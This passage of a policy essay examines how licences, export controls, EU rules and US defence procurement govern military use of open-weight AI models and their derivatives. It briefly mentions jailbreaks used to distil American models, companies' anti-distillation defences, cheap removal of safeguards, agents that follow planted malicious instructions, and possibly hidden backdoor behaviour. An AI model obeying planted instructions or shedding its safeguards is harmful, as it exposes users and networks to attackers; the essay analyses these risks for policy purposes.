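|---|---|---|
| Release | The developer | Anyone, since a release is public |
| Hosting | The model hub | The hub, the developer and other users, if the name or tags reveal where the file came from |
| Modification | Whoever alters the weights | Usually nobody else, unless they publish the result |
| Purchase | The buyer and its suppliers | Auditors, rival bidders and the supplier's employees |
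| Use | The person or unit running the model | Colleagues and system administrators, but no outsider if the computer is air-gapped |

A developer's licence claims to cover all five. Governments have mostly concentrated on release and purchase, which leave more of a record.

### Llama's military ban and Apache 2.0

Meta's acceptable use policy for Llama 3 prohibits use for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". The *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* repeats the ban and also forbids users from removing safety measures, so anyone who publishes an uncensored version of Llama 4 breaches it.

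In November 2024 Meta made an exception for American agencies and their contractors, including Lockheed Martin, Booz Allen, Palantir and Anduril, according to Deccan Herald. BOOM's *Meta Grants US Government Access to Llama AI, Contradicting Policy* reports that it also covered national security agencies in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. In September 2025 Meta added France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, NATO and the institutions of the European Union.

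The exceptions depend more on who the user is than on what the model does. They allow an American contractor to tune Llama to help choose munitions, but don't allow the Brazilian army to use it to schedule lorry repairs. Even the US Army seems to have used Llama before the rules allowed it. Its researchers built the second version of TRACLM on Llama 2 before the exception existed, so the ban would have covered their work unless Meta had given separate permission.

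Apache 2.0, a standard software licence, has no such limit. It gives everyone a permanent right to use, alter and sell the work for any purpose, provided that they pass on the licence, keep the existing notices and mark the files they changed. OpenAI chose it for gpt-oss and, in a short usage policy, asks users to obey the law. EdgeRunner therefore needed no exception to retrain gpt-oss-20b on infantry questions, and a Chinese military institute wouldn't need one either.

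A licence that bans military use mainly affects organisations that would face legal or commercial consequences for breaching it. A defence contractor can lose business if it breaches a licence, so it will ask for permission or choose another model. An army that is willing to ignore the licence can use the same model file and get the same performance.

### Why a foreign army is hard to sue

If Meta sued the Academy of Military Science over ChatBIT for breach of the Llama licence, it would first need to show that the academy had agreed to the licence. A contract binds only those who accept it, and someone who downloaded the leaked Llama as a torrent in 2023 did not accept the licence by doing so. A copyright claim needs no agreement, but it is unsettled whether copyright protects weights, since they are computed by a training program rather than written by a person.

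Meta would also find it hard to win a lawsuit against the PLA. American law generally shields foreign states from lawsuits, with exceptions for some commercial activity, and a Chinese court is unlikely to rule against the PLA for an American company. Even if Meta won in the United States, it would struggle to collect damages, because the same law protects a foreign military's property from seizure. Criminal law offers little more help. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* considers trade-secret and computer-fraud charges against people who distil American models, and concludes that indictments of people in China would be difficult to enforce.

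The biggest obstacle to enforcing a licence may be finding evidence of a breach. Outsiders know about ChatBIT because its developers published a paper. Without that paper, Meta would have had no known breach to object to. Punishing researchers for what they publish would mostly lead others to publish less.

### How licence terms disappear

Developers often drop a model's licence terms before it reaches an army. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared the licences of 1.6 million models and 140,000 software projects. In 35.5% of the links from a model to an application, the application's developers had replaced restrictive terms with permissive ones. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025), a study of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, found that derivatives also tended to move from restrictive commercial licences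 to permissive ones, often in breach of the original terms.

A derivative's licence tag can leave out the terms of its base model. DeepSeek published one of its distilled R1 models, built on Llama 3.1 8B, with a tag for the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. It notes further down the model card that the base model came under Meta's licence. Anyone who reads only the tag, or relies on software that does, will conclude that military use is allowed.

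DeepSeek can't give away rights that belong to Meta, so the restriction still applies in law, but each further copy makes it less likely that anyone will know about it. Meta's own pages on the hub require visitors to accept the licence before downloading, but many re-uploaded copies do not. A hub could reduce the problem by automatically copying the parent's licence to each derivative. This would work only when uploaders name the right parent, and those who want to evade a licence have a reason not to.

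### Export control and published weights

Export controls require a seller to get permission before sending something abroad. Once anyone in the world can download a file, there is no later shipment to stop, so intervening is only useful before publication.

The Biden administration issued the only American rule written for model weights, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, on 15 January 2025. The rule required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. The administration exempted published weights because it judged that their benefits outweighed the risks at the time. The rule also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open one, so each stronger open release would have exempted more closed models.

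Few models of any kind would have reached the threshold. Training takes about six operations for each active weight and token, a multiplication and an addition in each of the three passes that a training step needs. A model with 104 billion active parameters, the figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro, reaches $10^{26}$ operations after

$$\frac{10^{26}}{6 \times 1.04\times10^{11}} \approx 1.6\times10^{14}\ \text{tokens,}$$

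or 160 trillion, about ten times what Moonshot used for Kimi K2.

The rule never took effect in practice, because the Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. Published weights therefore remained outside export control. An unpublished military derivative may be subject to export control, because American arms-export rules cover technical data about weapons and may also cover a model that can reproduce such data.

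In October 2026 China's commerce ministry also proposed export restrictions on 23 AI technologies, including some for building models and agents, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A Chinese company would need permission to install a restricted model on servers abroad, but not to serve foreign customers through a website or an API. The draft exempts technology that open-source releases or papers have already made public, and offers a simpler licensing procedure for new open-source exports. Until a final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

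The draft would not affect derivatives of models that Alibaba has already published, but it would give Beijing some power to delay or refuse the next release. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, notes that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. If it did, PrismML and EdgeRunner could keep using the Qwen weights they already had, but would have to look elsewhere for better ones.

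### The response to distillation

An export rule on weights can't stop distillation, because only text crosses the border. The White House's response so far is a memorandum that Michael Kratsios sent to federal agencies on 23 April 2026. Axios reported that he accused foreign groups, mostly in China, of using proxy accounts and jailbreaks to extract American models' abilities. The memorandum commits the government to sharing information with AI companies, helping them coordinate and developing good defences with them. On penalties, the government promises only to "explore a range of measures", according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

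A bill in the House, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, would go further. The Foreign Affairs Committee approved it the day before Kratsios sent his memorandum. The government would have 180 days to identify the organisations that had extracted American models and the networks that sold them fraudulent accounts, and would publish their names. Officials would then vote on adding each one to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of organisations that need a licence to receive American goods and technology. The president could also choose to freeze their assets. The Just Security article defends this discretion on the grounds that a threat the president can withdraw gives a laboratory a reason to stop.

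The bill hadn't become law by mid-November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging Congress to pass it. The government also hadn't put any laboratory on the Entity List over distillation by mid-October, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026).

Listing would make it harder for a laboratory to buy advanced chips, but would not affect the weights it had already published. The Commerce Department listed Zhipu in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military. By autumn 2026, according to the House Homeland Security Committee, NIST had identified Zhipu's newest model as the most capable open-weight model yet at hacking. Zhipu might have done better without the restriction, but the listing did not stop it from developing a leading model. Listed Chinese companies have also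 set up new, unlisted subsidiaries within weeks, according to the earlier Just Security article. The rule meant to close that loophole was suspended until November 2026 as part of a trade truce.

Freezing a laboratory's assets would do more damage, some of it to Americans. A freeze could prevent an American hub from hosting the laboratory's files, and *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* warns that it would raise hard questions for firms that have built products on Chinese open weights. A firm with an old copy of Kimi on its servers pays Moonshot nothing, so it is unclear what the firm would have to stop doing.

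Companies have also strengthened their own defences. Anthropic stopped users from editing earlier parts of a conversation, which had been one way to draw out Claude's reasoning. It also limits suspicious accounts in stages and charges for some malicious requests even when they return nothing useful. Zhou reports Anthropic's claim that these and other measures cut extractable reasoning text by 90 to 99%. If that is right, they have had a bigger effect than any government measure. But student models can also learn from answers. The makers of Qwythos and Qwable trained on Claude's answers and added reasoning that Claude hadn't written. Distillers can also move to a less protected American model, which is why Anthropic wants other companies to adopt similar defences.

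Companies hesitate to share the necessary information because antitrust law restricts cooperation between competitors. *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* proposes official guidance like the joint statement of 2014, which assured companies that sharing information about cyberattacks was normally lawful. Such guidance would be cheap and wouldn't require anyone to prove how much a Chinese model had gained from distillation.

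### When a modifier becomes a provider in the European Union

The EU's AI Act gives providers of general-purpose AI models duties such as writing technical documentation, adopting a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training data. If these duties applied to everyone who fine-tuned a model, a hobbyist with one graphics card would have the same obligations as Alibaba. The European Commission (2025) therefore issued guidelines on when someone who fine-tunes a model takes on these duties.

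Someone who modifies a model becomes a provider if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. In practice, the Commission judges this by whether the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. If the modifier doesn't know that figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of $10^{23}$ operations, or a third of $10^{25}$ for a model with systemic risk, as the law firm Freshfields explains.

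Qwythos-9B shows how far away this line is. Its developer, Empero, trained 9 billion weights on about 500 million tokens, which by the same rule took about

$$6 \times (9\times10^{9}) \times (5\times10^{8}) = 2.7\times10^{19}\ \text{operations.}$$

If Empero doesn't know how much computation Alibaba used, the threshold is about $3.3\times10^{22}$ floating-point operations, more than 1,200 times what Empero used. Empero would have to train on more than 600 billion tokens to reach it. A threshold based on Alibaba's actual computation would probably be far higher. Alibaba trained the earlier Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, and if it used as many for this one, a third would be 12 trillion.

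Ordinary quantisation and merging involve no training, so they can't reach the threshold. LoRA takes less computation than the full fine-tuning in this example. A large company could reach the threshold by training someone else's model on trillions more tokens, and Huawei's accusers said it had done roughly this with Qwen. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes cases above the threshold as exceptional. Even then, the new provider's duties cover only the modification, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). Further training by the original developer doesn't create a new model, however long it takes.

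The test is easy to apply, but it measures effort better than danger. The House committees put the cost of removing the safeguards from Zhipu's model at a few thousand dollars of computing. That is far less than a third of the model's training cost, yet removing the safeguards may change what a user can do with the model more than a much more expensive fine-tune for customer service would. The Commission would also depend on the modifier's own records, since nobody can tell from a finished model file how much computation went into modifying it.

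Article 2 of the Act excludes AI systems that public or private organisations supply or use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A French army unit that fine-tunes a Mistral model for its own intelligence work is therefore outside the Act, however much computation it uses. Because the exclusion depends on the purpose, a contractor that sold the same derivative to a civilian police force would fall under the Act.

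### What American defence buyers may not use

Procurement rules are easier to enforce than licences, because the government is the customer and can refuse to pay. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532* reproduces the main American rule, which Congress passed in December 2025. The rule requires the Defence Department to remove "covered" AI from its systems and bars contractors from using it in their work for the department.

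Covered AI means any AI, or "successor" AI, that DeepSeek or its parent High Flyer developed. It also includes AI from any organisation that High Flyer owns, funds or supports, or in which it holds at least 20%. The Secretary of Defense can grant waivers for purposes such as research, testing, counterterrorism and critical missions.

The section treats companies from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea separately from its mandatory list. The Secretary had to consider issuing guidance against any of their AI that posed a security risk, and contractors have to comply only if that guidance exists. Without it, Alibaba's Qwen isn't on the mandatory list. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) describes a much wider ban, covering AI from those four countries in general, and Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security* (2026) takes a similar view.

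The section doesn't mention derivatives, so whether it covers them depends largely on the words "developed by". A volunteer who converts DeepSeek's R1 to GGUF hasn't developed a new model, so the ban surely covers the result. An American company that fine-tunes R1 for months can argue that it developed the new model. The word "successor" might cover such a model, or it might mean only DeepSeek's own later releases. Freshfields expects arguments about this.

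The Senate's bill for the 2027 financial year would settle many of these cases. Zhou reports that section 1651 names ten Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot, Zhipu and Huawei as well as DeepSeek. It would also cover models whose weights, parameters or training outputs are substantially derived from theirs through fine-tuning, distillation, quantisation or merging. The table shows how the wording of both applies to some typical cases.

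| Model in a defence contract | Section 1532, in force | Section 1651, proposed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's R1 in a volunteer's GGUF file | Banned | Banned |
| DeepSeek's R1 student, built on Llama | Banned | Banned |
| R1 fine-tuned by an American company | Unclear | Banned |
| Qwen fine-tuned by an American company | Allowed, unless the Secretary issues guidance that covers it | Banned |
| American model trained partly on Kimi's answers | Allowed | Banned if "substantially" derived |

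The fourth row matters to EdgeRunner, whose Tactical-7B probably began as Qwen2. The last row could affect Thinking Machines, whose Inkling was trained partly using Kimi K2.5. Section 1651 would give such companies a reason to hide which teacher models they used.

The Senate's wording isn't law, and the wider definition will bind contractors only if the final act contains it. On 8 December, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text based on its own version of the bill and the one the House passed in July. A separate bill from October, the China FIREWALL Act, would extend a ban to the whole federal government and to software built on Chinese models, so an American firm couldn't sell agencies an application that ran on Qwen.

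Freshfields expects the government to make contractors certify that they comply. The False Claims Act would then apply. Under that act, a company that lies to get federal money can owe three times the government's loss, and an employee who reports the lie can receive a share of the money recovered. Such an employee is more likely than an auditor to expose a hidden base model. A buyer that suspects one can also compare the weights with those of public models if the contract gives it access to the files.

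Some evidence suggests that a model's origin can matter for security. NIST reported in September 2025 that agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. This is a good reason not to connect DeepSeek to a military network without further work. But fine-tuning might reduce the weakness in one derivative and leave it in another, so a buyer would learn more from testing the product than from knowing where its base model was made. The strongest argument for banning models by origin is that a developer could deliberately hide behaviour that tests can miss. Public evidence is lacking that a Chinese developer has planted such behaviour in its released weights.

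### Restricting or delaying release

Nobody can recall a model once it is released, and most rules become hard to enforce after that, so some people would prefer to prevent the release of dangerous models altogether. The usual reply is that most of what an open model offers is available anyway. The useful measure is therefore its marginal effect, meaning the harm it makes possible beyond what closed models, other open models and web searches already allow.

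In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) examined earlier studies of misuse and found that the research was insufficient to determine the marginal risk of open models. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration reached a similar conclusion in July 2024. It advised the government to monitor open models and build the capacity to restrict them later, but not to restrict them yet.

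Open models have become much stronger since then, especially at hacking. According to a House Homeland Security Committee report, an American developer found in September 2026 that Zhipu's newest model could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release five months earlier. The same report describes breaches at several large South Korean banks that autumn, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. This is stronger evidence of harm than was available in the earlier debate, but it doesn't establish how much difference publishing the weights made, because the attacker might have managed with another model. DeepSeek also sells cheap access to its models through an API, and if the attacker used that, publishing the weights made no difference.

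The benefit of a restriction also depends on who else complies. If the American government had stopped Amazon from publishing Ergo this month, an attacker could still have downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is stronger on Raschka's index. The ban would have barely hindered that attacker, while Amazon's customers would have lost the leading American open model. A restriction would accomplish far more if it covered the world's strongest open model. That now requires China's cooperation, and China's draft export rules are designed to make open-source releases easier than other exports.

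Delaying a release is a milder option. OpenAI tried it with GPT-2 in 2019, publishing a small version in February and the largest in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Two researchers from Brown University had built and released a similar model in August, so the delay kept a model of this kind from the public for about six months. Mistral planned a delay of three weeks for Large 4. That is long enough to fix some software flaws that a model has found, but it makes hardly any difference to a biological threat, for which there may be no quick fix.

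Testing before release costs less than either, and can provide evidence for a restriction when one is needed. OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss is the best example. It compared a retrained version of the model with existing open models to estimate how much gpt-oss added to the biological capabilities already available. Such a test protects nobody if the developer publishes regardless of the result, and a developer has an interest in finding its own model safe. A rule that required outsiders to run the test and let them delay publication would deal with both problems in the countries that adopted it.

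### Openness as a source of strength

The argument for openness in defence is that a country gains when its allies build on its models. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, used this argument to justify the 2024 exception. According to Mobile World Live, he said government use of Llama would help establish American open-source standards in the global AI race. In remarks quoted by NDTV, Meta also presented the change as supporting the security of America and its closest allies.

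Meta had a commercial interest in saying so, but the House committees, which have none, partly agree. The committees warn at length about Chinese open models, but one of their main findings is that America lacks a competitive open alternative at the price and performance customers want. Their first group of recommendations is headed "Build the American Alternative". They compare Chinese models with Huawei's network equipment, which spread because it was cheap and good enough. Congress later set aside $5 billion to remove that equipment.

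The comparison is only partly convincing. A downloaded model needs no maintenance from its maker, and an air-gapped copy can't send data to Beijing or be shut down from there. A company can also replace a model without sending engineers to radio masts, although the committees say this can still take months. They are more convincing when they say derivatives are harder to find than radio equipment, because people rename them and build them into other products.

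American releases appear to win users in allied countries, as Ukraine's choice of Gemma for its national model suggests. Investors see a market too. According to Zhou, NVIDIA has put about $800 million into Reflection AI, an American start-up that released its first open-weight model in October. But more American releases won't necessarily displace Chinese ones, since customers can download both and will probably choose on quality and price.

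Adversaries can use open models too. For ordinary military work this drawback now looks small, because the PLA can build on DeepSeek or Qwen and gains little from another American model of similar ability. It would be larger if an American open model were clearly ahead of every Chinese one, particularly in hacking or weapons research. Open security tools help defenders find and fix flaws on their own networks, but they give attackers the same help, and an attacker who needs to find one way in benefits more than a bank that takes months to install a fix.
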